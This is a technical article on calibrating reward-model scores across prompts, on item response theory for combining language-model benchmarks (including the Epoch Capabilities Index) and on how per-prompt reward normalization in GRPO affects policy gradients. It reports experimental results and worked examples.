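The two responses are equally good and have equal raw scores, but the first four methods all rate the second response higher. They assume that the reference policy is equally good on both prompts, so they attribute any difference in its scores to the scorer. This removes real offsets when the assumption is true but introduces new ones when it is false.

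For some purposes this doesn't matter. A developer who wants to know how much training has improved on the reference policy should measure from that policy. But a developer who filters a dataset with these rewards will favor prompts where the reference policy is weak. The filter may keep a mediocre proof because the reference policy's proofs are terrible, and discard an excellent greeting because the reference policy's greetings are typically just as good.

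A reference response becomes a proper anchor once somebody measures its quality. If experts graded a few reference responses to each prompt on a common standard, we could estimate m(x) and add it back, so that q = m(x) + (r − mean reference score)/a(x). Adding more reward models can't replace this measurement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a panel's scores can't be used to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were that much better.

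The outside measurement can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single measure of quality cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. A developer can separate the two by using two measures with independent errors. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge model from outside the panel. That combination is available for mathematics and code, but poems have no exact verifier, so a fixed standard for them depends on people or models applying the same description of quality to every prompt.

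## Experiments on selecting responses across prompts

Subtracting a reference policy's average score removes a scorer's prompt offset, but it also removes any real difference in quality between prompts. Whether this makes scores more comparable depends on how much of a typical offset is error. Several experiments provide evidence on this by comparing scores for responses to many prompts with human ratings or other outside labels.

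### The Poolwise protocol

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test how well reward models filter data. A scorer ranks a pool of N responses to many prompts and keeps the K with the highest scores, where K is normally 30 percent of N. The measure of success is the average outside label u of the kept responses:

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K)/K.

Random selection gives the average of the whole pool, and sorting by the labels themselves gives the highest possible value.

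Poolwise splits a scorer's shortfall from this maximum into two parts. *Allocation headroom* is what the scorer could gain by changing how many responses it takes from each prompt while keeping its own order within each prompt. *Ordering headroom* is the rest of the shortfall.

Suppose a scorer is used to select two of four responses, two for prompt A and two for prompt B. It correctly ranks the responses to prompt A, which are rated 4 and 3, but on prompt B it ranks a response rated 1 above one rated 4. Keeping its top choice from each prompt gives an average rating of 2.5. Keeping both responses to prompt A would give 3.5, and keeping the two best responses would give 4. The allocation headroom is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the ordering headroom is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. A prompt offset shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it can change only the allocation headroom.

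The main pool contains four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The second pool contains eight summaries of each of 500 news articles, and the third, six responses to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. Keeping 30 percent of each pool leaves 454, 1,200 and 974 responses, respectively. The main scorers are six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings.

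### Subtracting reference means

For each HelpSteer prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled 12 reference responses from two small language models and subtracted the references' mean score from the score of each of the four candidates. This did not change the ranking within any prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Selection replaced |
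|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

Random selection gives an average of 2.83, and sorting by the ratings gives 3.73. Subtraction therefore removed three quarters of the Skywork-Qwen model's advantage over random selection. Half of its selected responses changed, and the new ones averaged 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

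Subtracting the reference mean shifted the selection toward prompts with worse candidates. With every reward model, the third of prompts with the highest-rated candidates lost between 29 and 102 of the selection's 454 places, and the third with the lowest-rated candidates gained between 28 and 91. When a prompt is easy, the candidates and the reference responses both tend to be good, so the subtraction hides how good the candidates are.

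Noise in the reference mean could also do harm, because it shifts each prompt's scores by a random amount. To estimate this effect, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead subtracted the average score of one, two or three of the other candidates. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one candidate and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. Assuming the loss grows linearly with the variance of the baseline, it would still be 0.10 to 0.17 with an unlimited number of candidates. Noise therefore seems to explain only part of the loss.

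Subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean didn't help either. Tuning the fraction on half of the prompts for use on the other half gave zero in every case but one, where it gave 0.1. Regressions that gave the reference mean its own weight changed the average rating by −0.01 to +0.02 compared with raw scores, which is no clear improvement.

The size of the loss depends on the reference policy. With six responses from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. Subtraction also worsened the selections of two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On the news summaries, five of the six reward models selected worse responses after subtraction, by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result for the sixth was almost unchanged. On IFEval, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six responses pass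 on 218 of the IFEval prompts and all six fail on 54, so for half of the prompts the pass rate depends only on which prompts are chosen, not on how the responses to each prompt are ranked.

Selecting responses by raw score across prompts can also do better than selecting within each prompt. On half of the HelpSteer prompts, the responses ArmoRM scored highest for each prompt had an average rating of 3.24. The 30 percent of responses it scored highest across all those prompts averaged 3.40, although this meant keeping more responses.

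Even so, the six reward models had an allocation headroom of 0.36 to 0.48 points with raw scores and an ordering headroom of only 0.04 to 0.06. The ordering headroom can understate how often the models misorder responses, because the ideal allocation can avoid prompts where the scorer has made a mistake. A better scorer could not gain the full 0.36 to 0.48 points, because the ideal allocation uses the ratings themselves, including their random errors, and each response has only one rating.

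### Training on prompt means

The other Poolwise experiment changed how reward models are trained. The squared error on a prompt's ratings splits into an error in their average and errors in the differences between responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model: one with the correct average rating for each prompt, one with averages shuffled between prompts, and one with the average left out of the loss. They trained all three on the same 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with four responses each, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts. The results below are averages over five training runs.

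| Parameters | Average used in training | Average rating of selection | Pairs ordered correctly within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, training on correct averages improved selection by 0.118 points over training without them (confidence interval 0.072 to 0.160). This increased the model's advantage over random selection, which scores 2.850 on these prompts, by almost a third. Comparison with the version trained on shuffled averages shows that the benefit comes from the averages being correct, not merely from adding a term to the loss.

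The models trained without averages ordered slightly more pairs correctly but selected worse responses. A developer comparing them on a standard benchmark, which tests only rankings within prompts, would therefore choose the worse filter.

Bradley–Terry training, which leaves the prompt offset undetermined, did even worse. In a separate experiment on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a Bradley–Terry model selected. When the two models chose the best of four responses to each HelpSteer prompt, the difference was 0.016 points and could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap in filtering therefore seems to come from comparisons between prompts.

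### Real and spurious offsets

Other measurements suggest that much of the variation between prompts is spurious. The *between-prompt variance share* is

share = V_between/(V_between + V_within),

where V_between is the variance of the prompts' average scores, corrected for chance, and V_within is the variance among responses to the same prompt. The share is 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score and about 0 if the averages differ no more than chance would produce.

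On HelpSteer2, the six reward models had shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while human ratings had a share of −0.01, which is zero within sampling error. On HelpSteer, eighteen scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for human ratings. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises the human share on HelpSteer to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were, but leaves it near zero on HelpSteer2.

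If HelpSteer2's ratings capture real differences between prompts, its figures imply that the reward models' differences between prompts are almost entirely error. But the ratings may hide those real differences, because annotators rated the responses to a prompt one after another and may have judged each relative to the other. The two datasets also differ in their annotators and in where the responses came from, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these explanations.

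They also scored every response after replacing its prompt with the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond." The six models' shares on HelpSteer2 were still 0.44 to 0.59. This variation must come from the responses, since answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format. On HelpSteer, however, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between −0.03 and 0.15, down from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts. The models evidently need the original prompts to identify which prompts have good responses.

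The correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 overstate how well offsets reflect quality, because both averages come from the same four responses. When the average score came from two of the responses and the average rating from the other two, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two pairs had a correlation of only 0.38, so the reward models did fairly well on HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding correlation was close to zero.

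One spurious offset is associated with prompt length. Among HelpSteer2 prompts with a single user message, all 17 models tested scored responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the two halves. For 10 of the models, the gap exceeded the human gap by more than chance would explain.

The share measures how much scores vary between prompts, not whether better prompts get higher scores, so a low share does not show that a model is a good filter. In the HelpSteer2 training experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on shuffled averages had a share of 0.20, while the model trained on correct averages had a share of 0.33. The model trained on shuffled averages was closer to the human value but selected worse responses.

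### Predicting user satisfaction

Real conversations can also provide labels across many prompts. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify how satisfied users were with chatbot responses, based on their follow-up messages. After discarding unclear cases, they had 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model, WildReward, predicts the probability that a response exceeds each level and outputs the expected level.

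Peng and colleagues tested whether WildReward's scores are comparable across queries, using 948 responses from other conversations, each labeled positive or negative. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The two responses usually answer different queries, so prompt offsets affect the result. WildReward did significantly better than conventional reward models trained on preference pairs.

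This test favors WildReward, because its training labels came from the same procedure and the same collection of conversations as the test labels. If some kinds of query usually leave users dissatisfied, a model could also do well by recognizing the query, without judging the response. In the Poolwise test on HelpSteer, WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six ordinary reward models, so its advantage didn't carry over to a different measure of quality.

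### High correlations and poor choices

Some scorers have the opposite weakness. They agree with outside labels about differences between prompts but choose badly among responses to the same prompt, as did the GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested. Most of the variance in its scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels lay between prompts, so its overall correlation with the labels was much higher than its correlation within prompts. The judge picked the best of four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

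Five other judges showed the same pattern on 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.31 and 0.23. Landesberg also fitted increasing curves to convert each judge's scores to the scale of the labels. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but didn't improve the choice of the best response, because an increasing curve can't reverse the order of two scores.

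Asking GPT-5 to choose the better of two responses was much more effective than comparing their separate scores. The judge captured 61 percent of the possible gain, up from 21 percent, largely because ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of pairs. A developer who also wants to filter across prompts would still need the separate scores.

Landesberg's results don't show that the judge would be a good filter. The reference labels are stored scores that only approximate quality, and the judge could agree with them partly because both have similar prompt offsets.

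### Predicting average rewards

As part of their work on routing, Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether offsets are predictable or purely random. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the rewards. They trained a linear model on half of the prompts to predict these averages from an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's text.

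With one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in average reward on the other half of the prompts, depending on the language model. Part of this came from differences between the four categories, but the predictions also explained 26 to 50 percent of the variance within coding and 19 to 34 percent within mathematics. Hasanaliyev and colleagues found this surprising, since Bradley–Terry training allows any offset for each prompt. They suggest that training on many prompts with few responses each may push reward models toward a single scale that generalizes across prompts.

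Reward offsets can be predictable even when the scale is wrong. A reward model that added a point to every poem would have a highly predictable offset, because an embedding easily distinguishes poems from programs. In a similar test on HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that embeddings predicted 7 to 31 percent of the variance in average reward, although human ratings did not differ detectably between prompts.

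In the routing experiments, sending each prompt to the model with the best predicted reward, adjusted for cost, beat sending it to the model with the best average in its category. This shows that the predictions capture how models differ on the same prompt. But prompt offsets don't affect routing, so these results are no evidence that the offsets are right.

### Cutoffs, leaderboards and training

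Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested fixed score cutoffs across prompts. Cutoffs that kept 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoffs kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six reward models. Some of this increase may reflect better responses, but developers can't assume that a fixed cutoff will keep a similar share of new data.

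Subtracting reference means is better justified when models answer different prompts, since an easy set of prompts would otherwise inflate a model's average. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different subsets of prompts in twenty random arrangements. With some reward models, the ranking by average score always matched the ranking on the full set, while with one it differed in 12 of the 20 arrangements. But subtracting reference means did not clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a large judge model given every prompt.

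Finally, they tested whether better filtering produces a better policy. They filtered the same training data twice, once using raw scores and once after subtracting reference means. The two resulting sets shared slightly less than half of their contents. They used direct preference optimization to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set. Both trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the original model, and neither of two judge models preferred one to the other. In one version of the experiment, the judges gave consistent answers on at most 27 percent of prompts when the order of the two responses was reversed. Training improved the models so little, and the judges were so unreliable, that the experiment could have missed a real benefit, but it provides no evidence that selecting higher-rated responses leads to a better policy.

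## Item response models and the comparison of models across benchmarks

Mismatched units also distort the averages that developers use to compare finished models. Suppose model M scores 0.80 on one task family and 0.40 on another, while model N scores 0.70 and 0.55. N leads on average, by 0.625 to 0.60. If the second family's judge had used only the lower half of the scale, halving every score, the second scores would be 0.20 and 0.275, and M would lead by 0.50 to 0.4875 even though neither model's responses had changed. M leads whenever the second family's scores are scaled by a factor below two thirds.

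*Item response theory* (IRT), a group of statistical models from educational testing, estimates each test taker's ability instead of averaging scores. It can put many benchmarks on one scale, but only if the same ability accounts for results on all of them.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the two-parameter IRT model, the probability that an examinee answers a question correctly is

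P(correct) = σ( a(θ − b) ),

where θ is the examinee's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a > 0 is its *discrimination*. The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. When θ is 1 higher than b, it is 73 percent if a = 1 and 88 percent if a = 2, so questions with high discrimination separate strong and weak examinees more sharply.

The three-parameter model adds a lower limit c, because even a weak examinee can guess right:

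P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ( a(θ − b) ).

On a question with four options, c might be 0.25, and an examinee with θ = b then succeeds 62.5 percent of the time.

The one-parameter, or *Rasch*, model sets a = 1 and c = 0 for every question. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an examinee and a question as the two contestants. With pairwise preferences, each prompt forms a separate component of the comparison graph, but in the Rasch model any examinee that attempts two questions connects them.

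IRT still weights some questions more than others. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the two-parameter model, the log-likelihood of θ is

θ Σ aY − Σ abY − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b))).

The second term doesn't depend on θ, and the third doesn't depend on the answers. Examinees who take the same questions therefore rank by Σ aY, the total discrimination of the questions they got right.

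Suppose each task family has the same number of pass/fail questions, with discrimination a₁ throughout the first family and a₂ throughout the second. M then ranks above N if 0.80a₁ + 0.40a₂ is greater than 0.70a₁ + 0.55a₂, that is, if a₁ is more than 1.5 times a₂. IRT estimates these weights from the data, giving more weight to questions whose results agree with the overall pattern. This is a reasonable way to measure a shared ability, but the weights don't reflect which family matters more to users.

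### The free zero and unit

The data don't determine the zero or the unit of the ability scale. For any positive A and any B, let

θ′ = Aθ + B, b′ = Ab + B, a′ = a/A.

Then a′(θ′ − b′) = (a/A)(Aθ − Ab) = a(θ − b), so every probability stays the same. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that an analyst must therefore impose two constraints, for example that a reference group's abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scale is much less ambiguous than with pairwise preferences, where each prompt has its own offset, because all connected questions share the same A and B.

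The spacing of the scale is also a convention. We could replace every θ with e^θ, change the formula to match, and get the same probabilities. In the two-parameter model, equal steps in θ represent equal changes in the log-odds of a correct answer to a given question, but they need not represent equal differences in capability.

### Linking separate calibrations

Fitting an IRT model to data is called *calibration*. Two separate calibrations generally have different zeros and units, and an analyst needs A and B to convert one scale into the other. The *mean/sigma* method estimates them from questions that both calibrations include. If these questions have difficulties b_X on the first scale and b_Y on the second,

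A = SD(b_Y)/SD(b_X) and B = mean(b_Y) − A·mean(b_X).

Suppose the common questions have a mean difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the new scale, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25 on the old scale. Then A is 1.25 and B is 0.5. A new question with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1 on the new scale has difficulty 3 and discrimination 0.8 on the old scale.

This is linear alignment, with difficulties in place of scores. It is better justified here than for scores on two prompts, because the same questions appear in both calibrations. When the calibrations share examinees instead of questions, the analyst can use the examinees' abilities in the same formulas.

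The mean/sigma method does not use discrimination, and one badly estimated difficulty can distort its result. Two other methods compare *characteristic curves*, which show the expected score at each level of ability. Haebara's method chooses A and B to make the two curves for each common question as close as possible. The Stocking–Lord method first adds up the curves of all the common questions, then matches the two totals. Opposite errors on two questions can therefore cancel in the Stocking–Lord method but not in Haebara's.

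*Joint calibration* avoids linking by fitting all the data at once, with a single set of parameters for each common question or examinee. This takes more computation as data accumulate. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) tested a less computationally demanding alternative on the Duolingo English Test, a language exam with continuously changing questions. They calibrated four quarters of data separately, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of people. To screen the anchors, they fitted a provisional mean/sigma link, dropped the worst-fitting 10% of questions, and repeated this up to five times. They then linked the quarters with a version of Haebara's method that limits the influence of outliers.

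The combined results closely matched those of a joint calibration. Difficulties correlated at 0.998 and log discriminations at 0.991, after the 1.9 percent of parameter estimates that had not converged were removed. Linking can therefore reproduce joint calibration even when the questions keep changing, as long as the overall difficulty of the anchor questions stays the same.

Language model developers have far fewer examinees. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly makes that model's result more precise but doesn't add an independent examinee, and that the precision of the question parameters depends mainly on the number of distinct models.

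### Thousands of models as examinees

Li and colleagues studied more than 3,000 language models, an unusually large group. They fitted the three-parameter model to subsets of five benchmarks, linked the subsets with the mean/sigma formulas, and used the results for *adaptive testing*. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next question at random from the five most informative at that level. It stops once it has asked at least 30 questions and the standard error is small enough.

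HellaSwag has about 5,600 questions. Ability estimates from an average of 41 questions, chosen adaptively for each model, had an average error of 0.157 relative to estimates from the full benchmark, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the average error was 0.240.

Two language models both answered 83.3 percent of the WinoGrande questions correctly but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues explain that the first did better on the harder questions. In a two-parameter item response model, difficulty alone would not cause this gap, because both language models took the same questions. But the harder questions also had higher discrimination, and the three-parameter model gives less credit for correct answers that could be guesses.

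Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23 to 31 percent of them by more than ten places, depending on the benchmark, but ten places is a small move in a list of thousands. The improvement in consistency is more informative. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande into random halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.943 using accuracy and 0.981 using ability. The correlation between GSM8K and a separate test of elementary mathematics rose from 0.504 using accuracy to 0.738 using ability, which suggests that the weights help measure something the two tests share.

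Question parameters also transferred fairly well to new models. On the science benchmark ARC, the average error in ability was 0.084 for models drawn at random. It was 0.091 for Mixtral models when the calibration excluded them, and 0.126 for models released after those used in the calibration. The larger error for later models suggests that developers should recalibrate as models change.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

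Many leaderboards publish only average scores, and few models have attempted every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat a whole benchmark as one item. Their formula is

score of model m on benchmark β = σ( α_β(C_m − D_β) ),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_β is the benchmark's difficulty and α_β is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models that attempted several benchmarks connect them, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.

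The research organization Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is another way of choosing A and B. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much benchmark units can differ. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A plain average would therefore count the same gain in capability more than twice as much on ARC-AGI.

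In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. The index now also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72 percent for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

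A mistake in choosing the anchor models changes the whole scale. Anthropic computes its own version of the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic once assigned 130 to a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the original has a capability of 1.81, the later release 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65. With GPT-5 still at 150, using the wrong release would stretch all distances by a factor of (2.65 − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.97), or about 1.24. A model that should score 174 would then score about 180.

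A score of 100 percent would correspond to infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9 percent before fitting. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on how this is done. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. In the method of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles the weight of its questions. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this problem with a similar model fitted to 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. Duplicating existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. But the reweighting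 hardly changed how well the rankings predicted results on other benchmarks, so its main benefit was resistance to duplicates.

### What one ability hides

M scores higher on the first task family and N on the second. No values of ability, difficulty and slope can reproduce these scores exactly, because with a single ability per model and positive slopes, the same model must have the higher expected score on both families. IRT treats the disagreement as noise and ranks one model above the other.

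Real models show the same pattern. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-dimensional formula of Ho and colleagues explains 81 percent of the variance on average. But Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, with strong programming at one end and strong vision and mathematics at the other.

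Epoch AI also publishes indices for individual domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives figures from before the latest revision of the method. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A developer who chose a programming assistant by the overall index would therefore have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

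These indices show which models are relatively strong in a domain, as battery scaling does, but they can't show which domain has improved more. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes every index rise at the same overall pace. The method fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each domain, even if the real improvement between them was much larger in mathematics than in software.

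An index without a fixed standard also can't show whether a model is good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

Differences in testing procedure can also be mistaken for differences in ability. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. They found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two procedures. A higher estimate can therefore reflect a more favorable procedure, unless the same models are tested under both and the analyst corrects for the difference.

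### Question parameters across languages

Translation is a demanding test of whether parameters are stable, because the questions are supposed to stay the same. Besides screening individual questions, Dhar and colleagues fitted all three IRT models separately in each language and compared the parameters. The average rank correlation between two languages on the mathematics problems was:

| Parameter | IRT model | Average rank correlation |
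|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | One-parameter | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | Two-parameter | 0.48 |
| Difficulty | Three-parameter | 0.47 |
| Guessing | Three-parameter | 0.35 |
| Discrimination | Two- and three-parameter | About 0.10 |

With the one-parameter model, difficulties correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Linking can't remove these disagreements, because changing A and B leaves the order of the difficulties and discriminations unchanged.

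To check whether the low figure for discrimination came from having too few models (about 100) to estimate it, Dhar and colleagues refitted the two- and three-parameter models on separate halves of the model pool and found strong agreement within each language. Translation therefore seems to change which questions separate strong models from weak ones. Since discrimination determines a question's weight, the same pattern of correct answers can lead to different ability rankings in two languages.

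Using more parameters also made it harder to choose a representative subset of questions. On a translated version of MMLU, Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the questions that were most informative under each IRT model, then compared language models' accuracy on this half with their accuracy on the full test. For language models not used in the fitting, the median rank correlation between the two accuracies was 1.00 with the one-parameter model and 0.69 with the full three-parameter model. The extra parameters did, however, improve the fit within most languages.

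### Rubric verdicts as test answers

IRT can also produce rewards for training. Developers often score a response by adding up the points for the rubric criteria it meets, so two responses can tie despite meeting different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, introduce Rubric Response Theory, which treats each response as an examinee and each criterion as a question. The probability that a response of quality z meets criterion j is

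P = Φ( a_j(z − b_j) ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A small network predicts the difficulty b_j and discrimination a_j from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that maximizes

(log-probability of the verdicts, given z) − z²/(2σ_z²).

The second term comes from a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the verdicts. Here the assumption is that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ_z². During training, the method repeatedly estimates z for the current responses, then updates the network to fit their verdicts.

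The choice of Φ affects the order of responses. With the logistic function σ and equal discriminations, two responses that meet the same number of criteria would still tie, but with Φ the difficulty of the criteria can break the tie.

Yazdani and colleagues trained policies on four sets of prompts, and GPT-5.5 judged every criterion. When they started from Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary GRPO with rubric points produced a policy that met an average of 73.4 percent of the criteria. Rubric Response Theory raised this by 1.7 percentage points. On the medical and science prompts, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points for criteria that the starting model often failed.

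The evidence for a general improvement is weaker. Each condition had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. With two other starting models, the differences from GRPO were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The method may be more useful for saving computation. Another version used the IRT parameters to choose which criteria to judge. On Qwen3.5-4B, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO while judging only half of the criteria.

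Yazdani and colleagues describe z as quality "specific to the rubric," and the prior doesn't put different rubrics on a common scale. Suppose a proof has quality 1 and is graded on criteria of difficulty 1, while a greeting has quality 0 and is graded on criteria of difficulty 0. Each response meets half of its criteria on average. If we subtract 1 from the quality of every proof and from the difficulty of every proof criterion, the probability of each verdict stays the same and the prior's penalty on this proof disappears. The prior therefore favors treating the proof and the greeting as equally good.

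A prior centered at zero for every rubric pulls the average quality of responses to each prompt toward the same value. If a policy writes excellent proofs and mediocre greetings, the fit can assign low difficulty to the proof criteria and high difficulty to the greeting criteria instead of showing a difference in quality. Using a network to predict difficulties from text may limit this, but the network is trained on the same verdicts and has no independent measure of quality. In two examples that Yazdani and colleagues selected after training, the predicted difficulty of a criterion fell as the policy learned to meet it. The criterion's wording had not changed, so on a fixed scale its difficulty should have stayed the same while the policy's quality rose.

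The prior can also change the prompt unit, because it pulls the estimate of z closer to zero when the verdicts provide less information. In a standard approximation with σ_z² = 1, the estimate from the verdicts alone is multiplied by I/(I + 1), where I is their statistical information about quality. If that estimate is 1, the reward is about 0.5 on a short rubric with I = 1 and 0.8 on a longer one with I = 4.

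GRPO standardizes rewards within each prompt, so the training results show only whether IRT gives better relative scores to responses to the same prompt. To compare a proof with a greeting, a developer would still need an independent measure of quality, such as expert grades, to determine A and B for each rubric.

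## What per-prompt normalization does to the policy gradient

Reward scores need less calibration for training a policy than for comparing a proof with a greeting, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not change the expected policy gradient, though rescaling them does. GRPO removes both the offset and the scale from its advantages by subtracting the mean reward of each prompt's sampled responses and dividing by their standard deviation, but the division also changes the objective that training maximizes.

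### Offsets, units and the drift penalty

Statisticians call the vector s = ∇log π(y|x) the *score function*, which is unrelated to reward scores. Its average over responses sampled from the policy is zero, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the expected update.

An offset can still make individual updates very noisy. Suppose a policy with one parameter passes a test half the time, and s is 0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the update from one response, r × s, is either 0.5 or 0. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.25. If the scorer adds 10 to every score, the update is either 5.5 or −5. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, so estimating the mean equally well takes 441 times as many responses. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 removes the noise, since the update is then 0.25 in both cases.

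Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the prompt unit, which multiplies the prompt's whole contribution to the update. A factor shared by all prompts matters less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish, but Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that the popular optimizer Adam cancels any overall rescaling of the gradient. Adam can't cancel a factor that differs between prompts, because it works on the sum of their gradients.

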